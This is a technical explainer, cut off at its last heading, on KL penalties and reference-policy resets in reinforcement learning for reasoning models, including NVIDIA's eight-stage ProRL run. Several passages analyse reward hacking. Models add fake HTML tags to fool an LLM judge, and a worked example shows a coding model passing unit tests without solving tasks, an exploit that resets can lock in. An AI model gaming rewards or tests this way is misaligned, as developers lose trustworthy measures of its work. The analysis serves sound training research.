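# Keeping the KL penalty and resetting its reference policy in long reasoning RL runs

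## The KL penalty, the reference policy and the reset

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that must pass unit tests. The model writes answers, the program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Many versions of the method also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the model called the reference policy. In most work, the reference policy is the model as it was before this training began. During 2025, many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty. Others, most explicitly NVIDIA, kept it but from time to time replaced the reference policy with a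 recent copy of the policy, a step called a reference reset.

### Learning from a group of responses

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by comparing responses with each other. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses (64 in DeepSeek's run), each response receives a reward r, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

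A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose 4 of 16 responses to a problem are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the advantage of the whole response. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. If all 16 responses are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

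GRPO uses a clip to keep each update small. It maximizes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Once ρ passes 1 + ε on a token with positive advantage, raising it further does not increase the objective. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token sampled with probability 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012.

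Clipping limits how far each update moves the policy from the sampling policy, but the algorithm refreshes the sampling policy with every batch, so the total change over a run has no limit. After several thousand small updates, the policy can be far from where it started. Limiting that drift requires a term that compares the policy with an older model, as the KL penalty does.

### KL divergence and the penalized objective

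The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a reference π_ref it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

where the average runs over responses y that the policy itself writes to prompt x. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, and say the reference gives each a probability of 0.5 while the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.37. Measured in the other direction it would be 0.51, so KL is a distance only in a loose sense. Because the samples come from the policy, the charge falls on answers that the policy favours and the reference does not.

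Training with the penalty means maximizing

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the penalty's strength. The best possible solution has a simple form, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, derives from the objective: multiply the reference's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescale so that everything sums to one. A correct answer with reward 1 thus gains a factor of exp(1/β) over a wrong answer with reward 0. A large β barely tilts the reference, and a small one concentrates nearly all the probability on the highest-reward responses. A response to which the reference gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

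Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so in practice the trainer estimates KL token by token. With q standing for the reference's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's probability of it, the usual estimate is

q − log q − 1

In the two-answer example, this estimate is 0.14 for the favoured answer and 2.39 for the other. The average, weighted by how often the policy produces each answer, is again 0.37. The plain log ratio has the same average but can be negative on single samples, whereas this estimate is never negative. This estimate of the divergence is unbiased, but its gradient is a biased estimate of the divergence's gradient.

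PPO-style training subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, before computing advantages. *DeepSeekMath* instead puts it directly in the loss, with β = 0.04. This leaves the KL term outside the clip, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out. The term contributes β(q − 1) to the gradient on each token, where q is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. When the policy makes a token far more likely than the reference does, the downward push levels off at β. When the policy gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the reference, the upward push is unbounded, though the policy seldom samples such a token.

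### Stability and anchoring

People have used the KL penalty for two different purposes. One is stability, which means preventing a training run from collapsing. The other is anchoring, which means keeping the policy close to behaviour that people had already reviewed and accepted. Much of the disagreement over the penalty comes from conflating the two.

Anchoring came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of human preferences trained on comparisons between the initial policy's responses. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain the reason for anchoring in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward used in training is only a proxy for the true reward, the quality that developers actually want. The proxy is accurate near the responses it was trained on, so a policy that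 stays close to the initial policy stays where the proxy is reliable. A policy that moves far away may find responses that raise the proxy without improving the true reward, which is reward hacking. Anchoring also tends to preserve habits of the initial policy that neither raise nor lower the reward, because changing them would increase the KL penalty without increasing the reward. Conservatism here means this tendency to preserve habits.

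*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a small test of the KL penalty's effect on stability, in controlled runs that trained models from scratch with a reward only at the end of each sequence. Without a KL term, GRPO collapsed, and its error rose over training. A KL term with β = 0.04 prevented this. These runs had no initial policy worth preserving, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the batch. It helped because the trainer reused each batch for several updates, and the penalty kept the policy close to the data used to compute the advantages. Toy runs like these are weak evidence about large pretrained models, but they show that a reference only one batch old can stabilize training. Such a recent reference can't anchor the policy to a model people have already accepted, because they have no more reason to accept it than the current policy.

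### The case for removing the penalty

The argument against the KL penalty that most later reports cite comes from *DAPO*, an open training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers released in March 2025. They accept the penalty for human-feedback training, where the aim is to adjust behaviour without going far from the initial model. But they say the restriction is unnecessary when a model is learning to write long chains of reasoning, because its distribution can move a long way from the start during training.

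This argument for removing the KL penalty is somewhat incomplete. A reasoning model has to change how it works through a problem, but it may not have to change in every other respect, and the KL penalty discourages all changes alike. The paper also doesn't measure the effect of removing the penalty. Its system, trained from Qwen2.5-32B, reached 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's comparable run, which reached 47%. The table of improvements over a plain GRPO baseline, which scored 30%, lists gains from changes to clipping, sampling, loss averaging and the handling of overlong answers, but has no row for the KL term.

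A second consideration, reward hacking, usually accompanies the first. Learned reward models are prone to hacking, so *DAPO* rewards only a correct final answer, on problems rewritten to have integer answers. It gives hacking as a reason for this choice of reward but does not connect it to the KL penalty. Lambert does, arguing that the penalty matters less with verifiable rewards because they are much less prone to over-optimization. If the reward is accurate everywhere, the policy does not have to stay near the reference policy to keep the reward accurate.

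Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, under two kinds of reward. With a rule-based reward, the KL penalty did not help. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.1% without it and 44.2% with it, and the 1.5-billion model scored 72.9% and 72.4%. When another language model judged the answers instead, the 1.5-billion model fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without the penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it. In the judged runs without a penalty, the team saw models produce extra brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge.

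An unregularized model can also get worse under a rule-based reward. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the same team found that such a model kept its gains on the easiest questions over 1,000 steps but lost ground on the harder ones after step 250. They count this as a form of reward hacking. That seems a broad use of the term, but the result does show that average reward can hide a decline on harder questions.

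### Who dropped it and who kept it

Removing the KL penalty spread quickly. *MiMo* (2025), the report on Xiaomi's reasoning model, says that dropping the term frees the policy's full potential without harming stability. *GLM-4.5* (2025) builds its reasoning training on GRPO and leaves the term out. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, calls removal common practice and says that it allows freer updates and led to neither over-optimization nor instability. These are developers' judgments of their own recipes, and *MiMo* and *Olmo 3* make their claims in lists of modifications, without an accompanying comparison. Still, several teams trained strong models without the penalty, which makes it doubtful that long reasoning runs need a fixed reference policy to stay stable.

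By 2026, omitting the KL penalty required little justification. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that recent large open systems have converged on omitting it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), about a model for science and mathematics problems, reports leaving it out because the policy and a reference together did not fit in the memory of two H100 processors. According to Lambert, GLM-5 also removes the penalty to speed up improvement. Lambert helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The TMax team found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0).

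Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the awkward case. Ackermann and colleagues list the Kimi team among those who kept the penalty for stability, whereas Lambert says that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy at all. The formula in *Kimi K2* (2025) explains how both can say so. For each response the training loss is the square of

r − r̄ − τ·log(π/π_old)

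where r̄ is the group's average reward, π_old the policy that sampled the response, and τ a coefficient that, in the report's words, "promotes stable learning". The loss is smallest when the log ratio equals (r − r̄)/τ, so a larger τ means a smaller move away from the previous policy. This is regularization, and a close relative of the KL penalty, but it contains no fixed reference. Moonshot kept a tool for stability and did without the anchor.

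Other developers have taken the same approach with different tools. Lambert reports that in long tasks with many tool calls, the failure that matters is drift from the sampling policy, partly because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities. TMax's instabilities were absent below five turns of interaction and grew beyond ten. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes one remedy, which is to discard a token's contribution to the loss when the two probabilities differ by more than a set ratio. Such a remedy doesn't refer to the initial policy, but the policy may stay fairly close to it anyway. Lambert notes from other researchers' work that training on a model's own samples tends to favour solutions near the original model even without a penalty, though developers can't strengthen this tendency with a coefficient.

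NVIDIA kept both the KL penalty and an explicit reference, on the ground that its starting model could already reason coherently.

### How a reference reset works

A run with resets follows a short loop.

1. Copy the initial policy and freeze the copy. This is the reference.
2. Train the policy on reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. The stretch of training up to the next reset is a stage.
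3. At the end of the stage, copy the policy as it now stands, or a recent saved version of it, and put this copy in place of the old reference.
4. Carry on training from the policy's current weights, and repeat from step 2.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), one of NVIDIA's reports on the practice, also reinitializes the optimizer's state at each reset. This state consists of the running averages of past gradients that determine the size and direction of the next update. NVIDIA calls resetting both the reference policy and the optimizer a hard reset. It is meant to stop the KL term from growing until it dominates the loss and updates shrink. NVIDIA's engineers reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving, while Ackermann and colleagues reset after a fixed number of gradient steps each time.

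Replacing the reference with the current policy reduces the penalty and its pull to zero, because q is now 1 for every token. The policy's responses don't change, and neither does its KL divergence from the initial policy, but the objective no longer contains a term that measures that divergence. Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues published in 2023, has a similar name but resets the policy itself.

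The effect of the KL penalty depends on how often the reference policy is reset. Without resets, the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the initial policy, as usual. If the reference is reset after every batch, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each step, similar to the Kimi K2 term. NVIDIA resets less often than every batch, using a reference that is older than the latest batch but newer than the initial policy.

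Resetting the reference policy predates NVIDIA's use of it. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* already set the reference to the current policy at the start of each outer round. In the same round, it also continued training the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% older data, because the old reward model might no longer be able to supervise the changed policy. In a run with a fixed answer checker, only the reference is updated, so if the policy has begun to exploit a flaw in the checker, the exploit becomes part of the next reference.

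## How far a policy can move when its reference is reset

Each reset returns the KL penalty to zero, and the policy can then start moving away from the new reference. How far it can move over a whole run depends on β, the number of stages and the reward. For an idealized trainer that finds the best possible policy at every stage, a short calculation gives the exact distance.

### The optimum of a single stage

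There is a short proof that the best policy for one stage is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β). Call this policy π* and write it out for a prompt x and response y:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's own responses, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z. Substituting this for r in the penalized objective makes the reference cancel:

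E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The policy π now appears only in the last term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which researchers fine-tuning language models later largely rediscovered.

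### Adding up the stages

Let π_0 be the initial policy and π_k the policy at the end of stage k. The first stage gives π_1 ∝ π_0·exp(r/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". After the reset π_1 is the reference, so the second stage multiplies by exp(r/β) again. In general, if π_(k−1) is proportional to π_0·exp((k−1)·r/β), one more stage adds one more r/β to the exponent. The rescaling constants depend on the prompt but not on the response, so they merge into a single constant. By induction,

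π_k(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x)·exp(k·r(x,y)/β)

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a case of mirror descent, a method that takes each step from the latest point and penalizes distance from that point. Ackermann and colleagues point out that, since k/β equals 1/(β/k), a run of k finished stages at strength β ends at the same policy as a single stage at strength β/k with the initial policy as its reference. Five stages at β = 0.3 are therefore equivalent to a fixed reference at β = 0.06. The values they tried in their summarization experiments fit this, with β between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets and between 0.03 and 0.10 without.

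Resetting the reference and lowering β on the matching schedule with the reference fixed share an optimum, but training may not reach it equally well with both methods. Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering β this way did worse than resetting.

If developers change the reward or β between stages, the exponent becomes the sum, over all stages, of each stage's reward divided by that stage's β. The sum still includes every reward the policy has trained on, even those that developers later corrected.

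### An exploit over four stages

Suppose a coding model can make unit tests pass without solving the task, and the initial policy does this in 0.1% of its responses to some prompt. The task is too hard for the model to solve, so this exploit earns reward 1 and every other response earns 0. With β = 0.5, each stage multiplies the odds of the exploit (its probability divided by that of all other responses) by exp(2), or about 7.4. KL values below are in nats.

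| End of stage | Probability of the exploit | KL from the stage's reference | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.058 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.45 | 4.61 |

With a fixed reference at β = 0.5, the probability of the exploit stays at 0.7% however long training lasts. A fixed reference at β = 0.125 would raise it to 75%, the same as four stages at β = 0.5 with the reference reset between them. Each stage multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the probability barely moves at first and then rises fast. Someone who inspected fifty responses after the first stage would probably see no exploit.

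Now suppose the developers repair the tests after stage 3, so that the exploit earns 0 like every other response. When all responses earn the same reward, the best policy under the KL penalty is the reference itself. With a fixed reference, this is the initial policy, so the penalty helps bring the exploit back down to 0.1%. With resets, the reference for stage 4 already produces the exploit 29% of the time, and the penalty keeps it at that rate.

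### Distance from the reference and distance from the start

The KL values for the four stages sum to about 0.81 nats, but the policy ends 4.61 nats from where it began. The two figures differ because KL weights each change in log-probability by how often the policy produces that response at the time of measurement. Stage 1 raises the exploit's log-probability by about 2, but the exploit makes up only 0.7% of responses at the end of that stage, so this adds little to the stage's KL. By the end of stage 4, the exploit makes up 75% of responses, and the KL from the starting policy applies that weight to the full rise of about 6.6.

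When every stage is solved exactly, the gap is the sum over earlier stages of (final expected reward − expected reward at the end of that stage) / β. In the example it is 2 × (0.742 + 0.697 + 0.461), or 3.80 nats. Huang and colleagues prove that expected reward never falls from one exact stage to the next, so none of these terms is negative, and the stage values can never sum to more than the distance from the start. In real training the sum can exceed that distance, for example when a policy moves away and then comes back.

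The KL term observed during training is even smaller than the sum. It drops to zero at every reset, and in the example it peaks at 0.45, a tenth of the true distance. Many training logs also report KL as an average per token, which makes it look smaller still. A value of 0.001 per token comes to 10 nats over a response of 10,000 tokens. Developers can measure the distance from the initial policy directly by keeping a copy of that policy and using it to score a sample of current responses, but the loss no longer requires that copy.

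### What a very small β permits

A policy does better than its reference on the penalized objective only if its KL divergence from that reference is less than its gain in reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1, this limits the divergence to 1/β nats per stage. The limit is 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 25 nats at *DeepSeekMath*'s β = 0.04. Some long reasoning runs have used β = 0.0001, at which one unit of reward offsets 10,000 nats.

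Moving all the probability onto a set of responses requires a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats, where p is the probability that the reference gave to the set. For the exploit above, this is 6.9 nats. Ten thousand nats would be enough for the policy to write only one particular string of more than 800 tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of 150,000. At β = 0.0001, switching entirely to the exploit adds a penalty of 0.0007 and raises the reward by 0.999, so the optimal policy uses the exploit almost all the time in the first stage, without any reset.

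Resets let the final optimum move much farther from the initial policy when β is large, but they make almost no difference when β is tiny, because a fixed reference barely restricts the optimum in that case. If a run at β = 0.0001 stays close to its initial policy, the main cause must be something other than the fixed reference, such as the learning rate, the clip or the number of updates.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of training with an unreliable checker. The KL term pulls the probability of wrong answers back towards its value under the reference, with a force proportional to β. Any β above zero prevents a total collapse into wrong answers. But if the checker is bad enough to favour wrong answers over right ones, the probability of right answers settles near (β/c)·log(c/β), where c increases as the checker becomes more misleading. With c = 1 and β =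 0.0001, that probability is about 0.09%. Resetting the reference then would make the penalty pull towards this nearly collapsed policy.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that training maximizes the plain reward minus the exact KL divergence and continues until it reaches the optimum. GRPO in its usual form meets none of these assumptions.

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, which changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty. When the exploit has a probability of 0.1%, the standard deviation is about 0.03, so the division makes its advantage about 32 times larger. The factor shrinks to 2 as the exploit approaches half of all responses. For very large groups, the reward and the penalty balance when the exploit's probability is about 17% in the first stage, instead of 0.7%. Small groups behave differently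 because, at a probability of 0.1%, about 98% of groups of 16 would contain no exploit and so give the model no training signal about it. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without this division, so the β/k rule fits their runs better than most.

The penalty is also applied token by token. This doesn't change the total, because the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' divergences. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that the optimal policy multiplies the reference's probability for each token by exp(Q/β), where Q is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference might continue. The optimum therefore accounts for where each token leads. But when trainers put the KL estimate directly in the loss, as in *DeepSeekMath*, they penalize each token for its own divergence and not for steering the response towards text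 where later tokens diverge.

The gradient of that estimate is also biased. On average it is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), which swaps the two policies and penalizes a rare response much less for becoming common. If the example is a single choice between the exploit and everything else, with plain rewards, the reward and the penalty balance in the first stage when the exploit's probability is about 50%. Normalization and the estimator both weaken the penalty in this example, so it is less strict in common implementations than in the textbook formula.

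Unfinished training usually leaves a policy closer to its reference than the optimum π* is. The identity behind the closed form implies that a policy short of the optimum scores lower on the objective by only β times its KL divergence from π*, which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* states as a standard fact. At β = 0.0001, a policy can be 100 nats from the optimum and lose only 0.01 in the objective. Closing most of that gap adds almost no reward, so the training signal to close it is weak, and a run may stop long before it reaches the optimum. The closed form gives the optimum and can't by itself predict how far a particular run will move.

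### What any number of resets preserves

If each stage is solved exactly, resetting the reference never changes the relative odds of two responses to a prompt that earn the same reward, because each stage multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Suppose a model initially adds a warning to nine out of ten of its correct answers to some question, and the warning doesn't affect the reward. After any number of exact stages, at any β, nine out of ten of its correct answers still carry the warning. This conservatism doesn't depend on the reference being old.

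The same property limits the total drift. As the number of stages grows, the exact policy approaches the initial policy restricted to its highest-reward responses. Its distance from the initial policy approaches but never exceeds log(1/p), where p is the initial probability of those responses. In the example, this limit is 6.9 nats.

But the rewards have to be exactly equal. If leaving out the warning earned an extra 0.01, perhaps through a small bonus for brevity, four stages at β = 0.5 would raise the odds of omitting it by only 8%. At β = 0.0001, a single stage would multiply those odds by exp(100), and the warnings would disappear.

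Responses with zero initial probability also stay at zero through every reset, as Huang and colleagues prove. This offers little protection in practice, since a language model gives almost every string some positive probability. In the exact solution, a tiny initial probability only delays an exploit's rise. At β = 0.5, an exploit first makes up more than half of all responses in stage 4 if it starts at one in a thousand, in stage 7 if it starts at one in a million, and in stage 14 if it starts at one in a trillion. A real trainer reinforces only the responses it samples, so it would probably never find the rarest exploits unless training on other responses first made them more likely.

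Relative odds are also easily disturbed, because a neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses. An update that makes one correct answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others, by amounts that depend on how similarly the network represents them. The network may not even be able to express the exact optimum policy. Huang and colleagues show that a simplified model, with fixed internal features and adjustable weights on top, can express the optimum only if the reward is a linear function of those features plus a constant for each prompt. There is no reason to expect a pass-or-fail reward to meet that condition.

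*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when training cannot reach the ideal policy, which is always correct and keeps the initial odds among correct answers. The trainer must then choose among imperfect policies, and a small β makes any advantage in correctness outweigh diversity. Suppose one policy is correct 99% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 nat from the initial policy, while another is correct 99.5% of the time but has a divergence of 10 nats because it repeats a few safe answers. The repetitive policy scores higher on the penalized objective whenever β is below 0.005/9, or about 0.0006. Some long reasoning runs use a β this small, so their objective would favour the repetitive policy even though the KL term is meant to preserve the initial one.

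If a stage ends early, the relative odds of two responses can shift even when they share no parameters. Under plain policy gradients, the update to a response's logit is proportional to its current probability, so the odds between two equally good answers shift further toward the more common one. With a fixed reference, the KL term would eventually restore the original ratio, though slowly when β is small. If developers reset the reference before that happens, the penalty will preserve the distorted ratio in the next stage.

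## NVIDIA's 2025 training run with eight stages

The formula for the exact optimum implies that resetting the reference should hardly matter at β = 0.0001. NVIDIA used that β in a long run on a small model, and *Scaling Up RL* (July 2025) reports that resets restored progress after scores had fallen or stalled. Either resets have an effect that the formula leaves out, or something else NVIDIA changed at the same times caused part of the improvement.

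### The model, the tasks and the settings

NVIDIA started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. This initial policy already wrote long, coherent chains of reasoning. NVIDIA trained it on about 136,000 problems in five domains, all with verifiable rewards.

| Domain | Problems | Reward |
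|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | 1 or 0 |
| Code | 24,000 | Fraction of tests passed |
| Science and technology (STEM) | 25,000 | 1 or 0 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Graded score |
| Instruction following | 10,000 | Graded score |

Some of these "verifiable" rewards are loose. A mathematics answer counted as correct if either of two checkers accepted it. This catches correct answers in unusual formats, but it also rewards a wrong answer if just one checker accepts it by mistake. Code that handled only the easy cases still earned partial credit. For the STEM problems, NVIDIA kept a problem only if GPT-4o judged that DeepSeek-R1's answer matched the known solution. This removes faulty problems, but also sound ones that R1 got wrong.

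NVIDIA sampled 16 responses per prompt, each up to about 8,000 tokens long, at a temperature of 1.2, which makes less likely tokens come up more often. It also took two features from *DAPO*. The first was asymmetric clipping, with bounds of 0.2 below and 0.4 above, which leaves extra room to raise a token's probability. The second was dynamic sampling, which skips prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

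The run took about 16,000 GPU hours on 32 H100 processors, or roughly three weeks. NVIDIA's researchers write of "hundreds of thousands of steps", but a later company post, *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, gives 2,000 steps for what appears to be the same model. (ProRL, for prolonged reinforcement learning, is NVIDIA's name for the method.) The lower figure is far more plausible because it leaves about 15 minutes per step to generate and score responses and update the policy, while 200,000 steps would leave only nine seconds for each.

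### NVIDIA's case for keeping the penalty

NVIDIA's researchers say that the argument for removing the KL penalty often applies to base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning, and that a model like theirs still benefits from the penalty.

At least two of the projects that NVIDIA's team cites for removing the penalty also started from distilled models. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder from a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The other project is Skywork-OR1, and the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct test of the penalty. The team first trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled model with β = 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint both with the same penalty and without it. With the penalty, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the KL divergence dropped quickly towards zero and the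 score on AIME 2024 levelled off. Skywork left the penalty out of its final recipe.

This counts against NVIDIA's claim that a capable starting model makes the penalty worth keeping, but less against its actual practice. Skywork's β was ten times larger, and its reference was still the original distilled model when the second phase of training began. The penalty therefore pulled the policy back toward that model, undoing changes from the first phase. Resetting the reference before the second phase would have removed that pull. Successful runs don't settle whether to keep the penalty either, since the same survey lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and also reported large improvements.

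NVIDIA's own evidence for the penalty comes from a test of entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy collapses, the policy concentrates on a few responses, so groups contain few contrasts between right and wrong answers and GRPO gets little training signal. NVIDIA compared plain GRPO at β = 0 with three alternatives: a penalty at β = 0.0001, *DAPO*'s higher upper clip bound, and an adaptive entropy bonus modelled on Skywork's. Skywork's bonus switches on when entropy falls to a target of 0.2 or below, and its weight grows while entropy stays under the target.

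Without the KL penalty (β = 0), entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. The adaptive bonus, the clip and the KL penalty each reduced the drop, to varying degrees. NVIDIA judged the adaptive bonus too sensitive to its settings and combined the clip with the penalty.

A very small penalty can slow entropy collapse in plain GRPO. NVIDIA reports no comparison of the wider clip with and without the penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty adds to the clip. Higher entropy also doesn't guarantee better learning. When NVIDIA tightened the lower clip bound from 0.2 to 0.1 in a separate test, entropy rose but scores got worse.

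### From Run 1 to Run 8

NVIDIA divided the training into eight runs and changed the recipe between them as problems came up. Its engineers watched KL divergence, entropy, response length and validation scores, and used their judgement to decide when to intervene.

| Run | Change | Hard reset reported | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, without instruction-following data | | Responses shortened, then grew as scores rose; scores became unstable and fell near the end |
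| 2 | None apart from the reset | Yes | Scores improved again while length stayed fairly steady |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | No | Responses suddenly lengthened |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that did not end properly | No | Responses shortened a little; gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt | Two | Length and scores rose together |
| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens; back to 16 responses | No | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

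The engineers report three resets. If there were no others, the eight runs make up only four stages, one of which includes Runs 2 to 5.

The early dip in response length probably came from the token limit and had little to do with reasoning. A response that hits the limit has no final answer and gets no reward, so the quickest way to raise the reward is to finish sooner. Skywork's team saw this in its 7-billion-parameter model, where about 40% of responses exceeded the 8,000-token limit at the start. Over the first 100 steps, the average reward rose mainly because fewer responses hit the limit, while accuracy among the responses that finished fell sharply.

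In Run 3, the model began repeating its answers and failing to produce the token that ends a response, and the KL penalty did not stop it. If the reference had not been reset since before Run 2, it was a policy from Run 1, which presumably ended its answers normally. The penalty had little force at β = 0.0001. The divergence from the reference on each extra token may also have been small, because most language models give further repetition a high probability once a text has started to loop. The engineers dealt with the problem by changing the reward.

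Runs 6 and 7 are weak evidence about the effect of resets, because NVIDIA also doubled the number of responses per prompt in that period. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses has about a 15% chance of containing at least one correct answer, and a group of 32 has about a 28% chance. More hard problems would therefore produce a training signal even without a new reference. The effect of a reset is also hard to isolate in run 8, because the longer limit let the model finish responses that would previously have received no reward.

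That leaves the step from Run 1 to Run 2 as the cleanest comparison, because the hard reset was the only change. The data, the token limit and the other settings stayed the same. When NVIDIA tried extending Run 1 without a reset, the score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell sharply. With the reset, validation scores kept improving.

### What could explain the recovery

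The contrast is good evidence that the hard reset helped this run. But NVIDIA reports no ablation that separates the effect of the new reference policy from that of resetting the optimizer state.

NVIDIA's researchers say only that the KL term "may" come to dominate the loss, and this explanation concerns only the reference policy. But the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* repeats it as the established reason why ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps.

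For most tokens, the KL penalty is very weak compared with the reward. Its downward push on a token is at most β, or 0.0001, while a correct response has an advantage of 1.73 when 4 of 16 responses are correct, which is about 17,000 times larger. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because the reward's push is noisy and partly cancels across responses while the penalty's is steady, but the gap is still very large.

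Even a tiny KL term can make up most of GRPO's loss while having almost no influence on the update. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the reward part of the loss is close to zero at the start of each batch, however strong its gradient is.

The penalty can still be strong on tokens that the policy has made rare. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 90% and the policy has reduced it to 0.009%. If the policy samples that token, the penalty pushes its probability back up with a strength of about 1, comparable to a typical advantage, and the token's KL estimate is close to 10,000. A batch contains millions of tokens, so it will include a few like this, and they could produce the sudden KL spikes that NVIDIA saw when progress stalled. Resetting the reference would remove these spikes immediately. This may explain how a reset can matter at a β where, according to the formula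 for the optimum, it shouldn't, but NVIDIA would have to publish the sizes of the penalty and reward gradients to confirm it.

Clearing the optimizer state might be as important as resetting the reference policy. NVIDIA used AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each update. After a burst of large gradients, the average of the squares stays high for a while, which keeps later updates small. Clearing both averages removes this effect. It also makes the first update unusually large, because with no history the ratio is 1 or −1 for every weight, so each weight moves by the full learning rate. Either change could help a stalled policy start changing again, even with the old reference still in place.

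Some evidence for this comes from outside language models. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023) studied Rainbow, an algorithm that plays Atari games by learning to estimate future reward. Rainbow solves a sequence of problems, each with a different loss function. They argued that the optimizer's running averages from an old problem contaminate the new one. Clearing the optimizer's state at the start of each problem improved performance significantly. Playing Atari is very different from GRPO on a language model, but a reference reset also changes the loss function, so the same concern applies. NVIDIA's later ProRL v2 does not reset the optimizer's state when it resets the reference.

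To separate the effect of the new reference from that of the cleared optimizer, a team could start four continuations from one checkpoint, with neither change, each change alone, and both. NVIDIA compared only neither and both, apparently with a single run of each.

The timing of the resets may make the recovery look slightly more impressive than it was. Scores on small tests such as AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, fluctuate, and a low score will often recover somewhat without any intervention. The extension of Run 1 partly answers this objection, because the engineers let training continue and saw a sharp fall. They report no such control for the resets in Runs 6 and 7.

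Long runs can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the reference policy. In NVIDIA's tests, lowering the sampling temperature to 0.6 early in Run 1 made both the reward and the AIME 2024 score decline. Skywork trained an early 32-billion-parameter version of its model on the DeepScaleR problems, the source of NVIDIA's mathematics data. The AIME 2024 score improved slightly, dropped sharply after 300 steps and ended where it had started. Skywork responded by choosing different problems. NVIDIA never identified what went wrong at the end of Run 1, so the reset may not have fixed the underlying cause.

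### Which snapshot became the reference

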